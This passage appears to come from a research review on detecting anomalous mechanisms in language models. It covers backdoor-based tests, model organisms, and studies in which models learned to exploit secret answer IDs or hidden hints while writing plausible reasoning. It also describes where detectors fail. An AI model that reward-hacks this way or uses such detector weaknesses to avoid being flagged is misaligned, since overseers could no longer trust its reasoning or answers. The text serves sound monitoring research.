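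Functional attribution is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per example on Gemma 2 2B, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it to check answers that a faster detector has already flagged.

They also suggest setting the threshold so that, for example, 5 per cent of trusted examples are flagged. Suppose the detector then catches 95 per cent of anomalies, and one answer in a thousand is anomalous. Out of 100,000 answers, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flags would be correct.

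### Do planted backdoors stand in for natural shortcuts?

Researchers use backdoors because they know exactly when the unusual mechanism is active. ARC recommended them as a clean first problem, but also called for tests on mechanisms that models learn naturally. For example, a model writing a story may have a character give a wrong answer because the model doesn't know the right one, or because the character isn't supposed to know it.

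A natural shortcut may not lie in flat directions. The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals used its shortcut on ordinary scans, so changing the weights behind the shortcut would also change the loss on those scans. If the trusted set came from the same hospitals, the shortcut would be part of the usual mechanism, and no detector of this kind should flag it. Keenan and colleagues accept that an evaluator must trust the mechanisms behind the trusted answers, not just the answers. In one test, the AUROC of the averaging version fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5 per cent of the trusted images contained the trigger.

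Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models given extra training on a narrow behaviour. Comparing their activations with those of the original models reliably revealed the subject of that training, and the paper concludes that the traces it leaves are artificially strong. *How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests checking for such traces before using a model as a test case.

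Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models using seven training methods. Within each group of models, they matched how often the habit appeared. They then tried to identify the habits with four interpretability methods, and how easily this worked still varied greatly with the training method. Habits mixed into a model's normal training were often among the hardest to identify. The tests did not involve flagging single answers, but they suggest that a detector's score on one kind of planted behaviour may not carry over to another.

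Some newer tests use shortcuts that models discover during training. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers to mathematics problems whose ID numbers were secretly the answers. The models learned to use the IDs while still writing plausible reasoning. The researchers classed an answer as coming from the shortcut if it was right with the original ID but wrong when they changed the ID.

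To detect these cases, Wang and colleagues calculated how the weights would have to change to make each response more likely, then sorted the responses into two groups by the direction of that change. A language model inspected 16 examples from each group to decide which group contained the shortcuts. In a similar test on programming problems, the method's F1 score, which combines the share of correct flags with the share of shortcuts found, was around 80 per cent. A language model that only read the reasoning scored about 10 per cent. The method worked less well once more than 90 per cent of responses used the shortcut, because the sorting tends to produce groups of similar size.

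In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler signal on similar models. They stopped the written reasoning after each step and measured how far the model's probabilities had already settled on a few possible answers. Models that used a hidden hint tended to settle early. For one small model, the signal had an AUROC of 0.87 on mathematics and 0.77 on code.

The mathematics test included only challenging problems. On an easy problem, a model might also settle on an answer early because it can work it out immediately, and a flag would then mislabel a sound answer as a shortcut.
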